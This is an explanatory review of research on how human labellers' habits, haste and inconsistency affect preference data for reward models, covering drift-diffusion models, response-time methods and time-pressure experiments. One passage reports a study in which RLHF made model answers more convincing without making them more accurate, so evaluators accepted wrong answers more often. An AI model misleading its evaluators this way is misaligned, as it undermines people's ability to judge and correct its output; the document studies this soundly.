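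Feedback from reviewers might not break a labeller's habit of picking bulleted answers. If Collins's model applies to labelling, picking the bulleted answer strengthens the habit even when a reviewer rejects the label. The labeller might avoid bulleted answers while the rejection is fresh in memory, then go back to picking them.

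## What the time taken to choose reveals

A preference label does not record how long the labeller took to choose. People tend to choose quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the two are close, so psychologists and economists use response times to judge how strongly someone prefers an option. Several recent methods for training reward models do the same, although a choice can also be fast because it is habitual.

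### How the drift-diffusion model works

The drift-diffusion model predicts both what a person chooses and how long the choice takes. A labeller comparing answers A and B gathers noisy evidence, which starts at 0. It drifts towards A at an average rate $m$, the difference in worth between the two answers, while random noise pushes it back and forth. The labeller picks A if the evidence reaches a threshold $a$, and B if it reaches $-a$ first. A more cautious labeller has a higher threshold. If the variance of the noise grows by 1 per unit of time, then

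$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2am}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{m}\tanh(am)$$

The first formula holds because the average of $e^{-2m \times \text{evidence}}$ stays the same throughout the process. It is 1 at the start, so at the end $Pe^{-2am} + (1-P)e^{2am} = 1$, and solving for $P$ gives the formula. For the second, the evidence at the end averages $a(2P-1)$, which equals $a\tanh(am)$. Dividing by the rate $m$ gives the time. (When $m = 0$, the mean time is $a^2$.)

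The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of $2am$. A reward model trained on choices alone therefore learns only the product of caution and preference. A cautious labeller with a mild preference ($a = 2$, $m = 1$) and a less cautious one with a strong preference ($a = 1$, $m = 2$) both pick A 98% of the time. But the cautious labeller takes 1.93 time units on average and the other takes 0.48, so their times distinguish them.

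### Haste with and without a habit

The labeller again chooses between the short, correct answer A and the long, wrong answer B. With $m = 1$ and $a = 1$, the labeller picks A 88% of the time, like the purely goal-directed labeller in the earlier example. If the labeller hurries and the threshold halves to 0.5, the rate falls to 73%. A's lead in the learned reward shrinks from 2 to 1, but A would stay ahead at any threshold above 0.

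Now suppose the labeller has a habit of picking long answers, which gives B a head start. The evidence begins at $z = -0.3$ instead of 0, and the chance of picking A becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{2am}-e^{-2mz}}{e^{2am}-e^{-2am}}$$

| | Picks of A | A's lead in the learned reward | Mean decision time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No habit, $a = 1$ | 88% | 2.0 | 0.76 |
| No habit, $a = 0.5$ | 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
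| Habit, $a = 1$ | 77% | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| Habit, $a = 0.5$ | 38% | −0.5 | 0.18 |

The head start covers 30% of the distance to B's threshold when the labeller is careful and 60% when the labeller hurries. Once the threshold falls below about 0.60, the labeller picks the wrong answer more often than the right one. Optimising harder can make up for a reward that has shrunk evenly, but not for one that has reversed.

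The example assumes that haste lowers the threshold but does not change the drift. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* (Chen and Krajbich, 2018) cites a large body of research supporting this. It also reports simulations of 50 people with and without head starts. Lower thresholds moved choices towards 50% in the people without head starts and made choices more extreme in those whose head starts matched their preferences. The assumption may be too simple for labelling, because a hurried labeller may not finish reading both answers, which would also weaken the drift.

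The example also assumes that a habit acts only as a head start. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption in their model, where habit strength sets the starting point and goals set the drift. In their simulations of a rat pressing a lever, devaluation reduced pressing sharply after 40 training trials but much less after 240. They acknowledge that the evidence for the head start is mostly indirect and comes from experiments in which people judge which way a group of dots is moving.

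*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* provides some more direct evidence. Sixty people practised a repeating sequence of twelve key presses over two days. Occasionally they could choose between the next key in the sequence and another key, one of which was more likely to earn a point. Their starting point shifted towards the next key in the sequence when it was also the better one, but they held the habit back when the other key was better.

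Other researchers model habit as a change in the drift. *The dynamics of functional brain network segregation in feedback-driven learning*, for example, measures habit strength as the difference in drift between trials that fit a trained habit and trials that conflict with it. If the labeller's habit lowered the drift from 1 to 0.7 instead of moving the starting point, A's share would be 80% at the higher threshold and 67% at the lower one, so haste would shrink A's reward advantage without reversing it.

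### Adding response times to reward learning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, start from a simple consequence of the two formulas. If a pick of A counts as 1 and a pick of B as −1, then

$$\frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average decision time}} = \frac{m}{a}$$

Response times help most when preferences are strong. With a threshold of 1, a labeller picks A 98% of the time if $m = 2$ and over 99.9% of the time if $m = 4$. It would take many labels to tell these percentages apart, but the mean response time nearly halves, from 0.48 to 0.25.

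Li and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to people in three existing datasets of choices and response times, then tested their method on choices simulated from the fitted models. Within a fixed total time, the method identified the best option more reliably with response times than without them. The people in these datasets were not labellers, and Li and colleagues warn that response times from crowdworkers may be unreliable because their attention varies.

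Their method averages repeated answers to the same question, whereas a preference dataset may contain only one label per pair. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, handle this by first making a rough estimate $\tilde r$ of the reward difference and a prediction $\hat t$ of the average time for each pair. They then choose the final reward difference $r$ to minimise the average of

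$$\big(Y - (T-\hat t)\,\tilde r - r\,\hat t\,\big)^2$$

where $Y$ is the choice (1 or −1) and $T$ the time it took. The middle term corrects for errors in the predicted time. Suppose the true reward difference is 1, the predicted time is 10% too high and the rough estimate is 10% too low. Without the middle term the final reward would be about 9% too low, but with it the error is only about 1%.

Sawarni and colleagues tested this on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images and their text prompts. They simulated both the choices and the response times with the drift-diffusion model, using an existing reward model in place of people's preferences. Their method learned the reward more accurately than training on choices alone. This shows that response times help if labellers behave as the drift-diffusion model assumes.

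*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes much less. It ranks each labeller's choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster ones. It doesn't use raw response times because some people read slowly and some texts are long. With simulated choices and times, the method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using 61–83% of the data.

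Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, with four labels for each pair. Here the times came from real labellers, and they were not a useful signal of preference strength, even when each labeller's times were compared only among texts of similar length. The researchers suggest that the task may have hidden the signal, because labellers also had to rate how strong their preference was, judge several qualities separately and justify their choices.

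The same method worked better when it measured the strength of a preference by agreement among the four labellers instead of by speed. Using agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. Using labellers' own ratings of their preferences as slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. But agreement is no better than speed at guarding against a shared habit, because labellers can agree as a result of that habit.

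### Mixed populations

Decision times could also help when labellers want different things. Suppose eight in ten labellers prefer A by 0.5 and the other two prefer B by 3. With a threshold of 1, A gets 59% of the picks, although B is better by 0.2 on average. Choices alone don't reveal how much more the minority cares, but its members decide in 0.33 time units on average, while the others take 0.92.

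*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that response times can be used to recover the average preference even if each anonymous labeller makes only one choice. The method weights each choice by its response time, giving fast choices far more weight than slow ones, then averages the weighted choices. With a threshold of 1, a choice made after 0.1 time units has a weight of 9, compared with 3 after 0.25 units and about 0.16 after 1 unit. The method estimates the threshold from the response times, but assumes that it is the same for every labeller.

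Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices by 98 participants between a smaller sum today and $10 later. They pooled the choices without identifying who made them and tried to recover the average of the participants' individual preferences. On a measure where 1 means that the estimate weighs money against delay in exactly the right proportion, their method, which combines choices with response times, scored about 0.998, and choices alone scored 0.993–0.994. The improvement is small because choices alone already scored close to 1. Echenique and colleagues also note that standard datasets for training chatbots don't yet record response times.

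Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times to predict the choices of people who were not in the training data. They gave a language model a few examples of a new group's choices, without retraining it. In an experiment where 42 people chose between pairs of foods, adding response times to 16 examples raised accuracy for unfamiliar people from 63.1% to 70.5%. These were real choices and times, but again not from people labelling AI outputs.

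### When a fast choice is a habit

All these methods treat a faster choice as a sign of a stronger preference. If labellers also choose quickly out of habit, the methods could give habitual labels more influence than ordinary training does.

Suppose two labellers with a threshold of 1 each pick a bulleted answer over one in paragraphs 90% of the time. One thinks bullets are better for the user, with $m = 1.1$. The other thinks the two formats are equally good ($m = 0$) but habitually favours bullets, so the evidence starts at 0.8 towards them. The first takes 0.73 time units on average and the second 0.36. From their choices alone, an analyst would estimate a preference of 1.1 for both. Dividing the average choice by the average time still gives 1.1 for the first labeller but gives 2.2 for the second, so using response times doubles the error in the second labeller's estimate.

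Kaufmann and colleagues rank choices within each labeller, which corrects for people who are slow overall. This doesn't help if the same person makes some choices by habit and others by careful comparison, because the habitual choices may still rank as the strongest. The weights for mixed populations could make the problem worse, since they give the fastest choices so much influence.

Some habits would cancel out. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, prove that the ratio of average choice to average time still equals $m/a$ when the starting point varies, provided it averages 0. The reason is that the drift has to cover the distance from the starting point to the threshold, so

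$$m \times \text{average time} = a \times \text{average choice} - \text{average starting point}$$

A habit of picking the answer on the left meets this condition if the company places answers at random, because each answer then gets the head start half the time. But habitually picking bullets or long answers does not meet it, because that always favours the same answer in a pair.

But habits don't always speed up choices. In the example with the long, wrong answer, the careful labeller took slightly longer with the habit than without it (0.83 against 0.76), because the evidence first had to overcome the habit's head start. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* reports that when experimenters controlled how long people had to prepare each response, habitual responses to a devalued outcome were not most common at the shortest times. A developer therefore can't remove habits just by discarding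 the fastest labels. That would also discard many easy choices in which one answer was obviously better.

### Data that could separate habit from strength

The share of picks and the mean time are not enough to tell a habit from a preference. A hasty labeller who really prefers bullets ($a = 0.7$, $m = 1.56$) would pick them 90% of the time and take 0.36 time units on average, just like the labeller with the habit.

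The times for each answer could distinguish these two labellers. If neither answer has a head start, the drift-diffusion model predicts the same distribution of times for both. The hasty labeller would therefore average 0.36 for both layouts, while the habitual one would average 0.25 when picking bullets and 1.32 when picking paragraphs. This comparison needs many judgements of the same pair, or of pairs closely matched to one another. If some pairs are easy and others nearly tied, most of the unusual picks will come from the nearly tied pairs, which take longer even without a habit.

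A change of goal gives a clearer test. Suppose labellers compare the two layouts once for a user who reads the answer and once for a user who listens to it. Bullets are better by 1 for the reader, and paragraphs are better by 1 for the listener. With a threshold of 1, labellers would pick the better layout this often, with these mean times:

| | For the reader | For the listener |
| --- | --- | --- |
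| No habit | 88%, 0.76 | 88%, 0.76 |
| Habit gives bullets a head start of 0.3 | 94%, 0.59 | 77%, 0.83 |
| Habit adds 0.3 to the drift towards bullets | 93%, 0.66 | 80%, 0.86 |

Either kind of habit makes labellers slower and less accurate when they choose for the listener. But the same difference would appear without a habit if bullets helped readers more than paragraphs helped listeners, so the company would also need new labellers for comparison, as in the devaluation test. Slowing down after the change would not by itself show that a labeller was goal-directed. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, decision times rose after devaluation whether or not a strong habit had formed.

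The two kinds of habit in the table are hard to distinguish using averages, but they differ in how choices vary with speed. A habit that gives bullets a head start makes the fastest choices lean most towards bullets, whereas a habit that changes the drift produces the same share of bullets among fast and slow choices. Experiments that impose deadlines can test this difference directly.

The data would need to include who made each choice, how many similar pairs that person had already judged, and what goal the instructions or the request gave. Reading time is harder to deal with because, as Sawarni and colleagues note, the time people need to take in the options may depend on the text. A slow choice between long answers could therefore look like a weak preference. A company could let labellers read both answers before revealing the user's goal, then time the choice from the reveal. Labellers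 could still form a preference while reading, but they wouldn't yet know which answer suited the user's goal.

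## Experiments that put choosers under time pressure

Labellers normally decide how long to spend on a pair, so a fast choice can mean an easy pair, a tired labeller or a habit. Experimenters can partly avoid this problem by setting a time limit. If habits act faster than deliberation, a short deadline should make habitual choices more common.

### Catching a habit before people correct it

In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) taught 22 people which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols. Everyone took part in two conditions, with different symbols in each. In one, they practised for four days, with 1,000 trials a day. In the other, they stopped as soon as they had learned the keys. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols and let people learn the new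 rule with no time limit. The four days of practice made no clear difference at this stage, and people needed about 40 trials to learn the new rule in either condition.

The difference appeared when the experimenters controlled the timing. People heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared at a random moment up to 1.2 seconds before that tone. With less than about 0.3 seconds to prepare, people could only guess. With slightly more time, those who had practised for four days often pressed the old key. In the first 0.3 seconds after accurate responses became possible, they did this 25 percentage points more often than after minimal practice. The gap shrank to 7 points in the next 0.3 seconds, but they still pressed the old key slightly more often even with 0.9 seconds or more to prepare.

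Hardwick and colleagues explain this with a race. The old response becomes ready first, and the new one replaces it a moment later. If $F_{old}(t)$ is the chance that the old response is ready by time $t$, and $F_{new}(t)$ is the same for the new one, then, leaving out lucky guesses,

$$P(\text{old key at time } t) = F_{old}(t)\,[1-F_{new}(t)]$$

In an invented example, the old response is ready after 0.4 seconds on 80% of trials and the new one on 30%. If the new response replaces the old one whenever both are ready, people would press the old key on 56% of trials. After 0.8 seconds the old response is always ready, but the new one is ready on 95% of trials, so people would press the old key on only 5%. The habit is just as strong at 0.8 seconds, but people have usually had time to replace it with the new response.

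In a second experiment, 14 people practised for 20 days and pressed the old key another 10 percentage points more often in the same early window. The model predicted an increase of about this size from speed alone, without a stronger habit, because people now prepared the old response sooner, which left a longer gap before the correction arrived. The number of slips under a deadline is therefore a poor measure of habit strength.

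These experiments changed which key was correct but left the value of each outcome the same. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* compares changing the correct key with changing an outcome's value, after identical training of 1,440 trials over six sessions. In a game, people learned which of two buttons earned points and a picture of a face or a landscape. The experimenters then swapped some of the correct buttons for 28 people. They told another 29 to stop pressing for one kind of picture because it had lost its value. In both groups, the time to prepare varied randomly from trial to trial, between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds.

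On an index where 0 means full adjustment and 1 means none, the group with swapped buttons went from 0.50 at the shortest preparation times to 0.10 at the longest. The devaluation group only went from 0.38 to 0.32. One reason for the smaller change is that hurried people often didn't press at all. At the shortest times they held back on about 22% of trials even when the picture still had value, and holding back for a worthless picture looks like successful adjustment. Some people in the devaluation group had also forgotten which building led to which picture, which more time to prepare would not fix. Scores on a quiz about this fell from 93% to 79% over the training, and people with lower scores tended to adjust less.

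A labeller comparing two answers has to pick one, so the experiments that swapped the buttons are probably a better guide than those that tested whether people could hold back. There is also some evidence from devaluation itself. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people responded correctly after devaluation, but more slowly. The slowing grew with training and was detectable only under time pressure.

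Time pressure doesn't always make people act out of habit, though. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, people held back from pressing a practised key when another was better, even with only 0.6 seconds to respond. Nobody had a longer deadline, so the experiment can't show how much the time limit mattered.

### When deliberation gets weaker

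A deadline could also make choices look more habitual by weakening deliberation without changing the habit. One way to study this is to give people a demanding second task instead of a deadline. Otto and colleagues (2013), in *The Curse of Planning*, found that people relied more on model-free learning while doing such a task, and that this reliance shifted from trial to trial as the demands changed.

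In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) tested whether practice changes how much a second task interferes with planning. People played the two-step task. In some blocks they also saw two numbers and had to remember, until the end of the round, which side had the number printed larger and which had the number higher in value. Among 22 people new to the two-step task, this memory task lowered the weight of planning ($\omega$) by 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.21. Among 23 people who had already spent two days on the two-step task, it made no detectable difference. The newcomers kept practising with the memory task, and by the third day their planning weight in those blocks had risen by 0.32.

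If the same is true of labelling, experience may make it easier for labellers to keep the user in mind when they are busy. The evidence is thin, because finding a clear effect in one small group but not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ. The second task also made the trained people's choices less consistent, though their balance between planning and cached values stayed about the same. A labeller who reacted this way would give noisier labels, which shrink the differences between learned scores without reversing them.

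*Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* describes a three-stage task in which people planned a limited number of steps ahead and relied on habit for later steps. They planned fewer steps when they had less time to decide. A hurried labeller might similarly check that the instructions for resetting a router are correct, but not notice that the user will lose access to the web page with the remaining steps as soon as the router switches off.

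### Training an algorithm on hurried choices

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) trained algorithms on hurried and unhurried choices. They asked people recruited online to choose 4 movies from a list of 42 and promised them a link to watch one. Each movie came with a real review and the name of a recommender, which suggested a particular race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so any preference for certain names had nothing to do with the movies.

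Participants also had one of two time limits, assigned at random. One group had 5 minutes, was told this was not much time, and saw a clock that counted milliseconds. The other had 15 minutes and was told this was plenty. Experiment 1 had 981 participants, intended to represent the US population by race. Experiment 2 had 753, all white men, which made it simpler to define a participant's own group. A recommender counted as own-group if the name suggested the participant's race or gender.

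The time the two groups took differed less than their time limits suggest. In Experiment 1, hurried people took 3.8 minutes on average and unhurried people took 5.7. Both groups saw about 26 movies, so hurried people spent roughly 9 seconds per movie and unhurried people roughly 13.

For each condition, Agan and colleagues then trained an algorithm to predict choices from ten facts, such as the movie's rating, whether it was in the participant's favourite genre, and the race and gender of the recommender. They trained each algorithm on 70% of the people in its condition and had both algorithms rank movies for the same remaining people.

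| | Own-group lead in people's choices | Own-group lead in the algorithm's ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, 15 minutes | 1.4 points | 1.0 places |
| Experiment 1, 5 minutes | 3.1 points | 2.7 places |
| Experiment 2, 15 minutes | 0.8 points (not significant) | 1.9 places |
| Experiment 2, 5 minutes | 0.5 points (not significant) | 3.3 places |

Two of the paper's figures need correcting or at least care. The unhurried lead in Experiment 1 is 1.4 points in the text but 0.9 in the regression table, where it is not statistically significant. In the same table, haste added 2.1 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 4.1, so the effect is only just significant. For Experiment 2, the text describes the hurried lead of 0.5 points as a 12% increase over the rate for other movies, but that rate is 12.7% in the table, so the increase is about 4%.

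In Experiment 2, haste did not detectably increase people's preference for their own group (the estimate is −0.3 points, with an interval of about −2.7 to 2.1). Yet the algorithm trained on hurried choices still ranked own-group movies higher than the other algorithm did. Agan and colleagues explain that single choices are noisy and an algorithm averages out much of that noise, so a bias too small to detect in the choices can show up in the ranking.

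This explanation is not very convincing. An algorithm can average away noise in individual choices, but not luck in the sample it learned from. If own-group movies happened to do slightly better among the people in the training data, the algorithm would learn this and apply it to everyone else. The difference would then be statistically significant in a test on more than 10,000 ranked movies, even though a new training sample might have reversed it. Ruling this out would require repeating the whole procedure, including the training, with new people.

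Oddly, the hurried people also had the smaller lead while their algorithm had the larger one. The unit of measurement may be part of the reason. If an own-group name adds 0.6 points to a movie's predicted chance of being chosen, it moves the movie up 2 places when neighbouring movies in the ranking are 0.3 points apart, and 4 places when they are 0.15 points apart. Hurried people may have paid less attention to everything else about the movies, which would bring the predictions closer together and let the same small bias move a movie further. Similarly, if hurried labels barely distinguished good answers from bad ones, a reward model's slight bias towards bullet points would decide more cases in best-of-N selection.

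Even the clearer result in Experiment 1 doesn't have to come from a habit. Agan and colleagues note that tastes in movies differ by race and gender, so a recommender's name could be a reasonable clue to whether one will like the movie, but they argue that a useful clue should also matter to people who aren't hurried. However, people with time to read the review need the clue less, so relying on it when time is short can be goal-directed. One could test this by telling participants that a computer had assigned the names at random. Anyone using the names as a clue should then ignore them, while an automatic preference would probably persist.

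A third experiment tested how a biased ranking affects people's choices. The 757 participants, all white men, had a 5-minute limit. Half saw the movies in random order, and half saw them ranked by the algorithm trained on the hurried choices from Experiment 2. This algorithm ranked own-group movies 8.3 places higher on average. The own-group lead in people's choices was 0.8 points with the random order and 4.3 with the algorithm's, according to the regression table (the text gives 0.9 and 3.6). People start at the top of a list, so the ranking led to more biased choices, which could then become training data.

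Agan (2025), a registry entry also titled *Automating Automaticity*, describes a larger follow-up with white men. It compares a 5-minute limit with no rush among 1,600 people, and a 1-minute limit with no rush among another 1,600. The researchers included the shorter limit because they don't know how fast people have to go before they choose automatically. The entry, last updated in July 2025, lists no results. The planned samples are large enough to detect a 2.1-point effect of haste, the same size as the effect in the table for Experiment 1. First estimates that barely reach significance tend to be too high, so the follow-up could miss a real effect if it is smaller than that.

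### The Facebook audits

The same paper contains the comparison of two Facebook algorithms that Kleinberg and colleagues cite. Agan and colleagues had 662 people in the United States share their screens and rate up to 60 posts in their News Feed. Among posts that a user wanted to see equally, those from friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places. For People You May Know, the list of suggested friends, the differences were −0.24 places in the United States and 0.15 in India, neither distinguishable from zero.

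The claim that Facebook users choose friends more deliberately rests on a survey of 300 people, not on an experiment that assigned users to hurry or take their time. The two activities differed by 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index, which is a small difference given how much of the argument depends on it.

The two audits also used different ratings. People rated how much they wanted to see each post and how familiar each suggested friend was. People probably know more members of their own group, and in the US data own-group suggestions were slightly more familiar. Comparing only equally familiar people could therefore hide a preference for the user's own group.

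The finding of no bias in friend suggestions is also less certain than it first appears. When the researchers reweighted the US sample to match the population, the estimate rose to 0.35 places, and the upper end of its interval reached about 1.2, which would be as large as the News Feed bias. In India, the difference between the two algorithms could be due to chance. The News Feed bias is better supported. It remained after reweighting, and in a subsample where people said how they knew each poster, it also appeared for posts from people outside the family. But these results don't show that haste caused the bias.

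### Time limits for people who judge documents and answers

A time limit can improve labelling. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, had crowdworkers judge whether documents were relevant to a search topic, with various time limits or none. The limits improved agreement with expert judgements, and the best results came with 25 to 30 seconds per document. Perhaps workers concentrate better under a time limit.

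Agreement with experts, however, does little to show whether judgments are habitual. A worker who has learned to look for the search terms in the first paragraph might agree with the experts most of the time and work faster than someone who reads to the end. The habit would show only on documents where that shortcut fails, or after the criteria for relevance change.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct, using answers from before and after RLHF. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate, and people accepted wrong ones more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 for programming. The time limits were the same before and after, so the experiment measured the effect of RLHF under a time limit, not the effect of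 the limit itself. People might also have made the same mistakes without relying on habit, because they were trying to judge correctness and the answers had become more misleading.

Neither experiment changed the goal or asked people which of two chatbot answers was better. An experiment on preference labels would need to do both.

### Telling habit from hurry

A time limit can be added to the earlier example of the reader, for whom bullets are better by 1, and the listener, for whom paragraphs are. The threshold is again 1 without a limit, and a habit gives bullets a head start of 0.3. The drift-diffusion model predicts that labellers would pick bullets this often:

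| What happens under time pressure | Reader, no limit | Reader, hurried | Listener, no limit | Listener, hurried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No habit, threshold falls to 0.5 | 88% | 73% | 12% | 27% |
| No habit, labeller skims and the drift halves | 88% | 73% | 12% | 27% |
| Habit, threshold falls to 0.5 | 94% | 92% | 23% | 62% |
| No habit, labeller overlooks 40% of the time that the user is listening | 88% | 88% | 12% | 42% |

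If every user were a reader, haste would hardly affect labellers with a habit, whose share of bullets would fall from 94% to 92%, but it would affect labellers without one much more. A company that ran an experiment varying only the time allowed could therefore see this difference and might conclude that the labellers with a habit were its most reliable.

The listener's choices distinguish a habit from a lower threshold or less careful reading. A lower threshold or less careful reading can bring the listener's share of bullets closer to 50%, but can't push it past that point, whereas the habit raises it to 62%. A weaker habit might not raise the share above 50%, so the experimenters should also compare the two kinds of user. If there is no habit and each layout suits its users equally well, time pressure moves both shares towards 50% by the same amount.

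It is harder to rule out that labellers overlooked the user's situation, because a labeller who misses that the user is listening will choose as if the user were reading. The experimenters could have labellers confirm whether the user is reading or listening before the answers appear and the clock starts. But this might hide the habit, as a reminder on the screen might.

A deadline can also change the results without changing anybody's choice. Suppose half the labellers are careful and pick bullets for the listener 12% of the time, while the other half pick them 80% of the time out of habit. Together they pick bullets 46% of the time. If the careful ones miss the deadline on half their pairs, and the company discards late labels, the recorded share rises to 57%. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* likewise counted only on-time responses in its main analysis. Experimenters should report how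 many labels each group missed, and on which pairs.

Hardwick and colleagues found most of the slips within about 0.6 seconds of a symbol appearing, but reading two chatbot answers can take a minute or more, so a 30-second limit would mostly cut into the reading. To catch a habit before the labeller corrects it, the experimenters could wait until people have read both answers, then reveal the user's situation and demand a choice within a second or two. They should vary the time allowed at random and include labellers with little practice, since hurried people who have never labelled anything might also prefer bullets.

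## What existing preference data and rating work show

The experiments so far tested people who pressed keys or picked movies, not professional labellers who compare chatbot answers. Existing preference data can't replace a devaluation test because they rarely record a change in the labeller's goal. The data do show how often people repeat their own judgements and which features they tend to favour in an answer.

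### Similar items, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues (ICML 2026) searched two public datasets for people who had judged nearly the same thing twice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people who chatted with 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100.

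Ghafouri and colleagues matched items using a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 (out of 1) in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same request twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

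Both percentages need careful interpretation. In an appendix, 55% of a much wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs are inconsistent at the same similarity threshold. PRISM participants saw up to four answers to the same opening message, so the wider pool may include pairs of different answers, which people should score differently if one is better.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs asked for the same thing in different words and that in the other four, one request was more harmful. By the paper's own coding, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases are people who correctly rated the more harmful request well above the other. Another 78 cases, or 11.6% of all comparisons, are clear failures. In 47 of them, people gave equivalent requests scores more than 30 points apart. For example, one person gave 100 to a request for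 steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. In the other 31, people rated the less harmful request higher by more than 15 points.

### Four kinds of response

Political scientists have known since the 1960s that many people answer the same survey question differently a few months later, apparently because they never had an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this idea to labelling and distinguish four kinds of response:

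- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to enter something.
- A constructed preference is a judgement that someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out, and might form differently next time.
- A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task, such as a confusing scale or an answer the person didn't read.
- A genuine preference is a real attitude, although the person may not have fully settled it.

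They would discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct preferences, fix the task where it produces artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

To see how common each kind was, they narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which one person had given different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same message. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54. A reader could see that reply as either balanced or evasive.

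The sorting depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, but this follows almost directly from their view that nobody could plausibly have a preference about such exchanges. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently. They also chose the 44 cases because the scores differed, so these cases can't show how often people gave the same score twice.

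The cases also show little about stability over time, because the whole PRISM task took about 70 minutes on average. After the opening message, participants rated two answers from the same model together, so some "repeats" may be identical answers from the same pair. Four of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, which might mean the person barely moved the slider.

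### The gap in harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the results in one direction. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and gave each person an inconsistency ratio for each theme,

$$\frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance for as many of their ratings picked at random}}$$

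People with below-median ratios rated requests an average of 13.2 points more harmful than the others did. The correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65.

But this ratio compares ratings of different requests, not repeated ratings of the same request. Li and colleagues chose requests at different levels of harm, so a careful person should give different ratings within a theme. Suppose one person rates five requests about children 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, while another rates all five at 90 because they mention children. The second person has the lower ratio and the higher average, which is the pattern in the data. That person may be responding to the topic out of habit.

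In the paper's simulation, panels of five people voted on whether each of 150 requests was harmful, meaning a rating above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of people disagreed with panels from the whole group on 17 requests, so filtering out the less consistent half would flip 11.3% of majority verdicts. The paper's figure is 18.6%, which seems to also include the 11 requests on which panels from the less consistent half disagreed with the whole group.

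Even 11.3% is probably higher than in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues favoured borderline requests. Their raters also scored requests rather than choosing between answers, and most reward models learn only from such choices. A rater who becomes stricter over an afternoon may lower every score by 20 points and still prefer the same answers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

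They answer several objections:

- Perhaps people simply weren't paying attention. They reply that inconsistencies remain among people who passed attention checks. But someone can pass a check and still pay no attention to a reply to "Hello".
- A more elaborate statistical model might absorb the noise, or the errors might average out over many labels. They reply that the four kinds of response need different treatment and that the errors lean towards leniency. The second part of this reply rests on the 13-point gap.
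- Repeat tests cost money. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project, which makes this their most convincing answer.

They also concede that human feedback may become less important and that nobody knows how widespread these problems are.

### Better repeat tests

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a more direct test. Participants compared two chatbot answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Someone with an 80% chance of picking one particular answer each time would repeat their choice at about that rate.

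People repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones, but with so few comparisons the difference could easily be due to chance. A changed choice isn't necessarily a mistake, because the questions were the participants' own and they may have wanted something else from the answer three days later.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students rate chatbot answers one at a time and also compare the same answers in pairs. The preference implied by a student's ratings matched the same student's direct choice in 60% of cases, counting "no preference" as a third option. Two different students making direct choices agreed about as often (59%). Students reversed their preference between formats in only 12% of cases, so most mismatches involved "no preference" in one format.

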